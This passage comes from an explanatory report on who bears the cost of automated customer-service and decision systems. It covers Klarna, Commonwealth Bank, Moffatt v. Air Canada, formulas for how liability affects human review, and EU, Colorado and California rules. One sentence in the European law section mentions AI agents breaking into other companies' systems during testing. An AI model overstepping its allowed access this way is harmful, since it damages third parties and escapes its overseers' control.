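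The time comparison overstates the AI's savings if the AI took the easier chats, as it probably did. Suppose staff used to need 6 minutes for the simple two-thirds of chats and 21 minutes for the rest, an average of 11. An AI that handles the simple ones in 2 minutes then saves 4 minutes on each, not 9. The fall in repeat inquiries is harder to dismiss, and it contradicts the Alibaba result, where repeat contacts held steady or rose. However, Klarna got its figure by comparing its own results before and after the launch, without a control group.

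The assistant also worked around the clock in more than 35 languages, which is the strongest argument for automating support. A customer who has a payment problem at midnight, or who speaks a language that none of the staff know, has no human alternative. If the AI solves a third of the problems that arise overnight, those customers get help hours sooner, and the others lose little if they can still reach someone in the morning. The Alibaba experiment could not measure this benefit because its control group always had a worker on duty.

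In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that there would "be always a human if you want". The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries the interview, describes a modest change, a pilot with two freelance agents who could log in from home when they liked. Klarna had never stopped using people for support, and it hoped this arrangement would eventually replace the few thousand people it already employed through outside contractors. Ivanova's *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (2025) reports that Klarna also expected its own workforce to keep shrinking, from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year, and that a spokesperson said the company was "still AI-first".

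Ivanova also quotes the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who tested Klarna's assistant in 2024. He found that it recited help pages accurately and passed him to a person quickly, so it acted "basically as a filter". In the hassle-cost model, this is a first tier that can't pay out but doesn't keep people waiting long. If the assistant transferred everyone that quickly, Klarna's customers had an easier time than Alibaba's frustrated ones.

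By November 2025 Klarna's assistant was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). Klarna's quarterly customer service and operations costs still rose from $42 million to $50 million within a year. The number of active users grew by 32 percent, however, so the quarterly cost per user fell from about 49 cents to 44.

Klarna maintains that customers are as satisfied with the AI as with people. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said customers had complained of generic answers and of an AI that could not handle more complicated questions. She also suspected that the savings had helped the company look good before it sold shares to the public in September 2025. Both accounts of the service may be true, because when most questions are simple, the average satisfaction score can hold steady while the minority with difficult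 problems fare worse, as the frustrated customers on Taobao did. Klarna has not published scores for that minority, so nobody outside the company can tell how much worse they fared.

### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank's reversal began with a measurement problem. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that in July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because a new voice bot was answering customers' calls. ITPro reports that the bank's stated aim was to automate simple requests and free staff for matters needing "empathy and experience". The bank justified the cuts by saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

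Staff told the union that calls were rising. Managers were offering overtime and had team leaders answering the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not disclose its call volumes. In August the bank withdrew the cuts. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

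Both claims about the calls could be right. Suppose customers made 30,000 calls a week and the bot handled 2,000, leaving 28,000 for staff. If calls then rose to 33,000, staff would have to take 31,000, more than before the bot arrived, even though the bot was doing what the bank said. A count of calls avoided also doesn't distinguish a customer whose question the bot answered from one who hung up.

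The 45 employees spent several weeks worried about their jobs before the bank let them choose between staying, moving to another role and leaving with a payout. The bank paid for the overtime. Some customers may have waited longer, but neither side has published waiting times. The bank reversed its decision because of workers who could see the queue and a union that could take it to a tribunal, so this case is weaker evidence that customers can discipline a company than the quick reversal suggests. The bank is still pursuing automation, and iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* describes plans to extend an AI agent that directs customers to the right support.

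### Reversals and results in 2026

More companies seem to be reconsidering replacing staff with AI. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) names Klarna and Ford, and Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) describes the same trend among employers more generally. Rehiring shows that losing staff hurt the company, but it is poor evidence of what customers lost.

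Some of these mistakes probably happened because companies automated before they knew what they would gain. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives that Ivanova describes, 64 percent said fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the expected return.

L'Oréal, the cosmetics company, has published a better result while keeping human advisers in the conversation. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reported that AI tools had cut the time to handle a case by 64%. An adviser who wanted to give a customer a discount code used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes, and now types a request. Shoppers at two of its brands, YSL Beauty and Kiehl's, can also track orders and get answers. Unlike the handovers on Taobao, faster handling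 by an adviser saves time for both the adviser and the customer. But the 64% figure measures speed, so it does not show whether more customers got what they needed.

### What it cost Jake Moffatt to win

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept requests after travel.

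Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November, the day before flying home. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails into February 2023, when Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the linked page. The airline still did not pay the refund and offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

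Moffatt then brought a claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal for small disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its contract with passengers, but did not supply them.

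On 14 February 2024 the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. News reports often give the award as C$880, which is the amount Moffatt had claimed. The damages were C$10 too low because the decision used C$1,630.36 as the total of the two fares, which add up to C$1,640.36.

| Moffatt's wrong answer | Size | Who paid first | Who paid in the end |
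| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overpaid fares | C$660.88 | Moffatt | Air Canada, except for C$10 |
| Interest over 15 months | C$36.14 | Moffatt | Air Canada |
| Tribunal fees | C$125 | Moffatt | Air Canada |
| Time spent on emails, forms and the claim | Unknown | Moffatt | Moffatt |
| Stress of a dispute after a death | Unknown | Moffatt | Moffatt |
| Airline staff who handled the dispute | Unknown | Air Canada | Air Canada |

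Moffatt, who had no lawyer, gathered the evidence and wrote the submissions alone, and the award included nothing for that time. At C$20 an hour, about 33 hours of this work would have been worth as much as the damages. Someone who earned more, or who had not taken a screenshot, might reasonably have accepted the coupon.

The calculation was different for Air Canada. If one misled passenger in 50 went as far as Moffatt did and the rest gave up, the airline would pay about C$16 for every C$661 it had wrongly kept, plus some staff time. But correcting a chatbot's wording costs little, and the employee who answered Moffatt in February 2023 said the airline had noted the problem so it could correct the chatbot.

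## Making the deployer pay: liability rules

Liability means that a court, tribunal or regulator can make someone pay for a wrongful decision. If the deployer has to pay, it bears more of the loss, which can make human review worth paying for even if nobody requires it. The effect depends on how many wronged people win and how much each win costs the deployer.

### What each lost case has to cost

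In the earlier example, the software gets 8 percent of cases wrong, a review costs $8 and corrects 80 percent of errors, and each error costs $400, of which the deployer bears $40. Review pays for itself once an uncorrected error costs the deployer $125, so liability has to add an average of $85 per error. If 5 percent of the people wronged win a case, each win has to cost the deployer $85 / 0.05, or $1,700, which is 4.25 times the $400 loss. Ordinary compensation of $400 would add only $20 per error and raise the deployer's share of the loss from 10 to 15 percent.

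If w is the fraction of wronged people who win, the general formula for the award is

A = (c / (p × r) − s × L) / w.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Award needed | Multiple of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1,700 | 4.25 |
| 1 percent of wronged people win, not 5 | $8,500 | 21.25 |
| 20 percent win | $425 | 1.06 |
| The software errs in 4 percent of cases, not 8 | $4,200 | 10.5 |
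| Reviewers correct 50 percent of errors, not 80 | $3,200 | 8 |
| A review costs $4, not $8 | $450 | 1.13 |
| The deployer bears none of the loss to begin with | $2,500 | 6.25 |

The share of harmed people who win compensation matters most and is the hardest to predict. About 8 percent of the people Michigan wrongly accused shared in the settlement, but that took a lawsuit that reached the state's highest court. The share also depends on the award, since more people will sue for $1,700 than for $400.

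The calculation also assumes that the deployer does not discount future awards. Michigan's settlement came about nine years after MiDAS stopped deciding cases alone. To a deployer that discounts future costs by 8 percent a year, a payment nine years away costs half as much as one made today, so the award would have to be about $3,400 instead of $1,700. However, what the deployer spends defending a case it loses counts towards the $1,700.

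Finally, the example gives every case the same risk. In the version where 1,000 cases carried a 35 percent risk and 9,000 carried 5 percent, the deployer already reviewed the risky ones. An award of $1,700 would change nothing, because reviewing the other 9,000 saves the deployer money only if each win costs it at least $3,200. To give the deployer a reason to do every review that is worth its cost, an award would have to make it bear the whole loss, which takes $7,200 per win, or 18 times the loss.

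### Damages and who claims them

Courts usually award the actual loss, which takes work to prove, and someone who has lost $400 may not bother. A fixed sum removes the need to prove the loss. American credit reporting law, for example, allows between $100 and $1,000 for a wilful violation. If each winner received $1,000, 8.5 percent of wronged people would have to win before the deployer would pay for review. Triple damages, which the Californian cardholders are seeking from Bank of America, would turn a $400 loss into $1,200 and lower that figure to about 7 percent.

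Multiplied damages give successful plaintiffs more than they lost, which many people consider unfair and which may attract false claims. Some American states send part of a punitive award to a public fund. The defendant still pays the full award, but wronged people have less reason to sue.

A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, gives the deployer a much stronger incentive to review decisions. If half the people wronged are paid, $170 each is enough to make review worthwhile for the deployer. If the deployer thinks such a lawsuit has only a one-in-four chance of success, the amount needed rises to $680 each. Any lawyers' fees the deployer pays add to its incentive, though they don't compensate the claimants.

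Regulators can act without waiting for anyone to sue. Bank of America's fines came to about $1,200 for each wrongly denied report. In the worked example, a fine of that size would be enough if the deployer expected at least a 7 percent chance of paying it. Equifax's fine came to about $1.60 per dispute. Even if only one dispute in ten went wrong, that is $16 per error, far below the $85 needed in the example.

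### Careless deployers and careful ones

Strict liability makes the deployer pay for a wrongful decision no matter how careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the loss it would prevent on average. The same comparison determines whether a review is worthwhile for everyone together. By Hand's test, a deployer is careless if it skips an $8 review that would prevent $25.60 of expected loss.

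A negligence rule can give deployers a stronger incentive to review cases than strict liability does. Suppose courts treat a deployer that reviews every case as careful, so it owes nothing for the errors its reviewers miss. Review then protects it from liability for all 800 errors instead of 640, and the award needed to restore review falls from $1,700 to $1,360. But claimants have to prove carelessness under this rule. If that lowers the share of wronged people who win from 5 to 4 percent, the award needed rises back to $1,700.

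Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, expects proof to be a serious obstacle. Selbst writes mainly about people who act on software's advice, such as doctors, and gives four reasons why negligence law will struggle:

- People buy AI to find patterns they cannot see themselves, so they often cannot foresee its errors.
- Human attention and judgement have limits that working with machines exposes.
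- AI adds security weaknesses to decisions that did not previously involve software.
- AI's errors can fall more heavily on some groups than others.

Under negligence law, people are liable only for harm they could have prevented by taking more care. If errors become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology", injured people will regularly lose their cases.

This describes a doctor using a diagnostic tool better than it describes a manager who has dismissed the reviewers. An audit of 1,000 decisions shows the manager roughly how many people the software will wrong, though not which ones. Bank of America knew before it relied on its filter that identifying fraudsters properly would require detailed reviews. A claimant may therefore have a stronger case by challenging the decision to remove review than by challenging a single error. That argument helps only where negligence law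 applies, and Selbst notes that American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, does not regulate lending.

### The deployer, the vendor or both

Making the vendor pay can weaken the deployer's reason to check the system's advice. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models an operator who decides whether to do something risky after getting advice from an AI system. The advice is sometimes no better than chance, and the operator can pay for a check that may reveal this. The vendor can spend money on making the system more accurate, but outsiders cannot see whether it did.

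Suppose the risky action earns the operator $100 and has a 30 percent chance of causing $400 of harm to others, and a check shows that the AI's advice is worthless. If the operator would have to pay for the harm, it won't take the action, which would lose it $20 on average. If the vendor would pay instead, the operator goes ahead and keeps the $100. Because it would do so whatever the check showed, it has no reason to buy one unless a bad outcome would also damage its reputation.

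In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the vendor invests in accuracy only if it faces the threat of liability. They conclude that the operator should pay only if this leads it to check. Once the technology is accurate enough to use without checks, making the vendor liable improves it further. They also consider making the vendor liable only if the operator did its own checking. This better preserves the vendor's incentive to improve accuracy and the operator's incentive to check, but a court would have to be able to establish whether the operator checked.

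Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, find more support for making the user pay for all losses. In their model, a user who will bear the losses pays less for an inaccurate system, so the vendor gains by improving it. This no longer holds when users trust the system too much, because the vendor can profit from their misplaced trust and they put too little effort into their own judgement. Sharing liability with the vendor can help with both problems.

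Overconfidence also directly weakens the effect of liability. If the deployer in the worked example believes that its software errs in 2 percent of cases rather than 8, each win against it must cost $9,200 before it will pay for review. Deployers who never audit are therefore likely to respond less to a given award than the formula predicts.

### Where jurors put the blame

American juries often divide fault by percentage, and the percentages determine who pays. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens when jurors want to blame the AI itself, which cannot pay anyone. They gave 199 Americans two scenarios each out of four, all involving a $100,000 loss:

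- A scammer faked a kidnapping with a cloned voice that a fan of the victim had posted online.
- A man with a kidney condition ended up in hospital after following an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast.
- An AI system leaked a novel after the author's friend uploaded the manuscript.
- An AI agent deleted a shop's records while fixing a neighbour's website.

In the first phase, participants divided fault among the victim, the company behind the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided it again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money and answered again.

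In the first phase, 36 percent of participants gave the AI some of the blame in at least one scenario. Three of them gave identical first answers but then reassigned the AI's share in quite different ways.

| Share of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
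| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

Participant A gave the company all of the AI's blame, much as an employer answers for an employee. By that standard, B and C both moved blame onto people who should not have had it, as did 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI. But B only increased the three remaining shares in proportion, as American courts commonly do when one wrongdoer cannot pay. If that counts as neutral, only C moved blame, along with 27 percent of those answers. The range from 27 to 73 percent comes from a disagreement about how much of the AI's blame the company should take, so a larger sample would not narrow it.

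The differences cost victims money. Where victims' own share of fault reduces their damages, a victim could recover up to $90,000 under A's answer and $75,000 under C's. Under B's answer, if the other defendant has no money, the victim gets $47,000 when each defendant owes only its own share, and $88,000 under joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect everything from one defendant. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. The rule would not help in the 24 percent of cases where the blame moved only to the victim.

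The proposal raises the worry that jurors might invent fault to make a rich company pay, but few participants seemed to do so. After participants learned about a legal threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that never heard of one.

In each scenario, a private individual used the AI and stood between the company and the victim, whereas in most of the decisions studied here, the affected person, such as a benefit claimant or bank customer, usually deals with the deployer directly. Two scenarios gave no sign that the company had caused the harm. The participants were university graduates from an online panel who answered alone, while real jurors deliberate, and judges or tribunals decide many disputes over benefits and accounts. When there is no user, blame taken off the AI can go only to the deployer or the claimant. An unanswered questionnaire or a missed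 deadline would give jurors an easy reason to blame the claimant, but the experiment did not test this.

### Lost money under European law

The European Union's new product liability directive makes manufacturers pay for defective products without proof of fault. It covers products sold or first used after 9 December 2026, and software now counts as a product. Under the adopted text, European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), people can claim only for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and for the loss of data that they do not use for work. Financial losses that result from one of these also count, such as an injured person's lost wages. The directive expressly excludes liability for pure economic loss, privacy breaches or discrimination alone.

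Most of the losses in the ledgers so far therefore fall outside the directive. A customer whose bank freezes an account has lost the use of money, as has a passenger misled about a fare, like Jake Moffatt. A trader banned from Instagram has lost profit and perhaps working files, which the directive also excludes. Someone who permanently lost private photographs might have a claim, but not if the platform later restored them.

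A person who became clinically ill because of a false debt comes closest to having a valid claim under the directive. A public agency that builds software for its own use may count as its manufacturer, and the directive can apply to products made for publicly funded services. The claimant would still have to persuade a court that a wrong calculation made the software defective, because the directive defines a defect in terms of safety.

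The vendor is a more likely target for claims than a deployer that only buys the system. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand becomes liable for harm to people but not for lost money. It cites JPMorgan as a company that leaves its customers to bear the losses its agent causes. Contracts cannot exclude liability under the directive, but they can shift financial losses where national law allows. People can also sue under national law or claim compensation for breaches of data protection rules.

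A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some of those claims easier. It would have let courts presume that AI operators were at fault for a broad range of harm, according to De Chiara and colleagues. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, and no replacement has followed. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. But that law mostly regulates how companies build and use AI, and does not give wronged people a general right to damages.

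Recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems have revived the debate over liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses who should answer for harm caused during testing, before a product is on sale. A law written mainly for such incidents would do little for someone whose account an automated system has frozen.

### How Colorado divides fault

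Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. When someone sues over discrimination in an important decision that software influenced, the court divides fault between the deployer and the vendor (the "developer" in the bill) according to how much each contributed to the violation. The vendor is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to. If damages are $10,000 and the court puts 70 percent of the fault on the deployer, the deployer owes $7,000 and the vendor $3,000.

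The act also voids any contract under which a deployer or its vendor reimburses the other for damages caused by the other's own conduct. This means a deployer cannot make its vendor pay the $7,000, so it still has a reason to check. The act does not let a court shift part of the fault to the claimant unless existing law allows it.

These rules apply only to discrimination claims. An error that affects everyone equally, as Robodebt's averaging did with anyone in irregular work, would usually fall outside them. The act exempts fraud prevention, content moderation and customer service triage. It covers lending, insurance and public benefits, but it defines a deployer as a person doing business in Colorado, which leaves some doubt about whether a state agency qualifies.

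An earlier Colorado law would have imposed a general duty of reasonable care. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the legislature dropped this duty after critics said it would stifle innovation. The new act keeps duties to inform people and, within limits, to offer human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

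In the worked example, a $20,000 penalty would restore review if the attorney general imposed it for one wrongful decision in 235. But the act gives most first offenders 60 days to correct a violation without penalty. The legislature also budgeted only $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, to cover an expected two-fifths of one employee's time.

| Field | New EU directive | Colorado's fault rules | Main obstacle elsewhere |
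| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit fraud detection | Possibly recognised illness | Fraud prevention exempt | Government immunity, short deadlines |
| Content moderation | Possibly lost private data or illness | Exempt | In the US, a 1996 law that shields platforms |
| Credit and banking | Not for lost money | Lending, but only for discrimination | Arbitration clauses |
| Customer support | Not for lost money | Triage exempt | Losses too small to sue over |

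### Arbitration clauses

Many American banks and online services require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, and the same clause often bars group claims. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in tax on a phone, the US Supreme Court ruled that states cannot refuse to enforce such clauses on the ground that they bar class actions. *Battle v. Microsoft*, filed in 2023, concerned a man whom Microsoft's AI search had confused with a convicted terrorist. The judge paused the case in October 2024 pending arbitration. European consumer law makes arbitration clauses much harder to enforce.

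In the worked example, the necessary payment rises from $170 back to $1,700 without the class action. Arbitration can also backfire on the company. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate more than 5,000 couriers' claims one by one, with filing fees of about $1,900 each. That fee alone is more than $1,700, before any award. Arbitration providers have since changed their fees for mass claims, so deployers may not face the same bill again.

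### Government immunity

Public agencies have protections that companies lack. American states generally cannot be sued for damages in federal court without their consent, and their own courts often set short deadlines. These barriers delayed Michigan's claimants for years. Multiplied damages are even harder to get, since the US Supreme Court ruled in *City of Newport v. Fact Concerts* (1981) that local governments are immune from punitive damages in federal civil rights cases. Under the formula, damages require a large multiple when few people win, but that multiple is often unavailable against an agency.

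Immunity protects public services, since an agency that pays out millions may have less money for reviewers. The threat of a large award may also have little effect on officials who will have left their jobs before it is made.

### Insurers and AI

Insurance normally weakens the effect of liability. Suppose a policy pays 80 percent of each award and the premium is the same whether or not the deployer reviews cases. The deployer pays a fifth of each award, so an award has to reach $8,500 to have the same effect as a $1,700 award without insurance.

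Some insurers are now excluding AI from liability policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that let insurers leave generative AI out of general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. The broader exclusion matters more here because general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, and many of the systems that wrongly freeze accounts or accuse claimants do not use generative AI.

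An insurance exclusion for AI restores a large deployer's full incentive to check decisions, since the deployer pays awards from its own funds. A small deployer may go bankrupt instead, leaving claimants unpaid. The most useful policy for both would cover AI but charge a lower premium when a deployer can prove that people review its decisions. Insurers would need error rates to set that premium, and few deployers collect them.

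### Caution, exclusion and price

Liability rules can also make deployers pay too much. If each win cost the deployer in the worked example $20,000, an uncorrected error would cost it $1,040 on average, and it would review every case with a risk of error above about 1 percent. Counting everyone's costs, review is worthwhile only above 2.5 percent, so reviewing the cases between those two thresholds would waste money and delay decisions.

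Liability for only one kind of error can also increase the other kind. A platform that is liable for wrongful bans but not for missed abuse can reduce what it pays by banning fewer accounts, which lets some people who send threats keep theirs. Where the law also lets victims of missed abuse claim, the platform has to weigh both kinds of error. Courts would find claims over missed abuse harder to judge, since the person who sent the threats is more to blame than the platform that missed them.

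A deployer may also stop using good software. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, making the vendor liable can lead the operator to use AI less than it should, because the operator knows it will have little reason to check the system and fears for its reputation if something goes wrong.

A more serious objection is that deployers will drop the customers whose cases are hardest to judge. Suppose the software errs in 35 percent of one group's cases, perhaps because their incomes are irregular, and the deployer already reviews those cases. If each uncorrected error costs the deployer $125 instead of $40, its average cost per case in this group rises from $10.80 to $16.75. A bank that makes one such decision a year about each customer, and earns $15 a year from each, would now lose money on this group and might close their accounts, leaving them without a bank. Rules that require banks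 to offer basic accounts reduce this risk. Benefit agencies cannot turn eligible people away, though they can make applying harder.

Liability will also raise prices. In the original example, the deployer's cost per case rises from $3.20 to $10 once awards lead it to review every case. Even if it passes on the whole $6.80, customers gain an average of $17.60 per case from the review. The gain would be smaller if claimants spend much time and money to win awards. Customers whose cases the software almost never gets wrong would not gain, and would pay $6.80 more to protect other people.

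## Requiring access to a person: how to write the duty

Liability lets a deployer skip human review as long as it is willing to pay for the results. A legislature can also require the deployer to provide access to a person, whether or not that saves the deployer money. This duty can help people who would never sue, but only if its wording covers them. Lawmakers in California, Colorado, Britain and the European Union have recently worded it quite differently.

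California's AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, is the main example here. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026):

- A business with more than $500 million in annual revenue must let Californian customers ask for a person, during its regular hours, on every channel where it offers customer service.
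- It must make a good faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day.
- Once a customer has reached a person, the business must try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and all the waits together under an hour.
- Only public prosecutors can enforce the act. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

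The bill started out much stricter. The office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur announced a five-minute limit in *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces Right to Human Customer Service Act* (2026). By September the legislature had raised the limit to 15 minutes and dropped a compulsory phone line, a complaints process and the attorney general's power to write detailed rules.

### Who has to provide a person

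A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small firms the cost of keeping staff on hand. But revenue is a poor guide to how much harm a company's decisions do, since a small firm that screens tenants can hurt people more than a large furniture chain.

AB 1609's other limits matter more. It covers only businesses, so it leaves out every public agency. It covers only services that customers pay for, and it excludes those with a free option and a paid upgrade. It also exempts hospitals, credit reporting agencies, and phone and water services that comply with the state's own service rules. The writer Cory Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, calls the exempt industries "the worst offenders". The table shows how the final text applies to Californians in the same situations as the people described earlier.

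| Person | Does AB 1609 apply? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone falsely accused of benefit fraud | No | An agency is not a business |
| Someone banned from Facebook | No, or unclear for paying subscribers | The service has a free option |
| Someone with a wrong entry at Equifax | No | Credit reporting agencies are exempt |
| Azuri Moon, whose benefit card the bank froze | Unclear | Depends on whether cardholders paid for the service |
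| An air passenger misled by a chatbot | Yes | The passenger bought a ticket |

The act therefore misses most of the cases in benefits, content moderation and credit files. It does reach ordinary paid banking.

Companies had an argument for leaving out free services. Internet Works, a trade group for online companies, told legislators that one standard for every user would mean higher prices or fewer services. A ten-minute conversation with a $30-an-hour agent costs $5, which is more than some free apps earn from a user in a year. The cost argument is weak for Meta, whose 2025 revenue was roughly $57 for each of its roughly 3.5 billion daily users. A legislature worried about cost could require free services to provide access to a person only when they close an established account, since most people never have an account closed.

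A duty can also fail to cover a decision that two companies share. A German applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, to explain their credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the applicant could have had rights only against the lender, which did not know how the score worked.

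### What sets off the right

AB 1609 applies when a customer asks for a person. California's law on food delivery apps, as Customer Experience Dive describes it, lets the apps use automated support but requires them to connect the customer to a person promptly if it cannot deal with the problem. Business groups opposing AB 1609 wanted it to have the same condition. This condition saves staff time on questions that software can answer, but a customer's request is easier to prove than a failure of the software, which someone has to judge, usually the company or its software. On Taobao, the monitoring program handed over frustrated customers late.

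The drawback is that people may ask for a person when they don't need one. Doctorow replies that customers will happily choose a chatbot if it is any good, but that may be too optimistic. In a survey of 594 consumers cited in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), 81 percent said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. On Taobao, customers gave the AI lower ratings even when it saved them time.

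European law instead regulates the decision itself. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the exception is contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the ban applies even if nobody invokes it.

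The European Commission proposed loosening this in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. Member states seem to have had doubts too. The Council of the EU circulated a compromise draft in February 2026 that left the change out, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Any change would need the European Parliament's agreement. Britain already made a similar change in its 2025 act, which relies mostly on human intervention after the decision.

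The earlier example of 10,000 cases shows the harm such a move can do. Reviewing every case cost $80,000 and prevented $256,000 of loss. Suppose the deployer reviews only on request, and 5 percent of the 800 wronged people and 0.5 percent of everyone else ask. The resulting 86 reviews cost $688 and correct 32 errors. Each dollar spent on review prevents far more loss, but 768 errors remain instead of 160. Counting everyone's costs and losses, review on request is better than reviewing every case only if more than about 71 percent of wronged people ask, and that ignores any harm done before the review. In the American study of unemployment claims, no group of wrongly denied workers appealed more than about 28 percent of the time.

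A right that depends on a request needs good notice. Colorado's new law requires deployers to give people information within 30 days of an adverse outcome, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data, and that a mathematical formula would not do. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the material to a regulator or court, which decides what she may see.

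### Six versions of the right

| Law | What sets it off | What the person must do | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's AB 1609 | A customer asks | Provide customer service | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| GDPR Article 22 | Software alone makes a significant decision | Intervene, and hear the person's side | In force since 2018 |
| Britain's 2025 act | The same | The same | In force since February 2026 |
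| EU rules on online financial contracts | A consumer asks | Explain the contract | Applied from June 2026 |
| EU consumer credit rules | Software helps assess a borrower | Explain, and review the decision on request | Due to apply from November 2026 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Software materially influences an adverse outcome | Review and reconsider, within limits | Starts 1 January 2027, enforcement on hold |

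The EU directive giving consumers a right to reach a person covers only online contracts for financial services, such as loans, insurance and investments, and does not require a phone line. Wilson (2026) described the right more broadly in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, reporting for the Irish station Newstalk that shoppers would soon be able to speak to someone by phone. Consumers who use an online tool can ask for a person before signing, and afterwards "in justified cases". Ireland's finance ministry was still putting the rules into effect in July, after the June start date.

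The consumer credit rules do more for refused applicants, because they include a review of the decision itself. They also apply when software is only part of the credit assessment, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee approve the result.

Colorado's law covers a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service, or gives them materially worse terms, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). ArentFox Schiff reports that the person can have wrong data corrected and obtain human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". That phrase could undo the right, because a court might take it to mean worthwhile for the company. The deployer in the worked example could then refuse reviews that are worth more than three times their cost.

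The law's start date is also uncertain. Elon Musk's AI company xAI is challenging it, and LawFuel reports that the state cannot enforce it until 14 days after a court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes writing its rules to make that request.

### The argument over fifteen minutes

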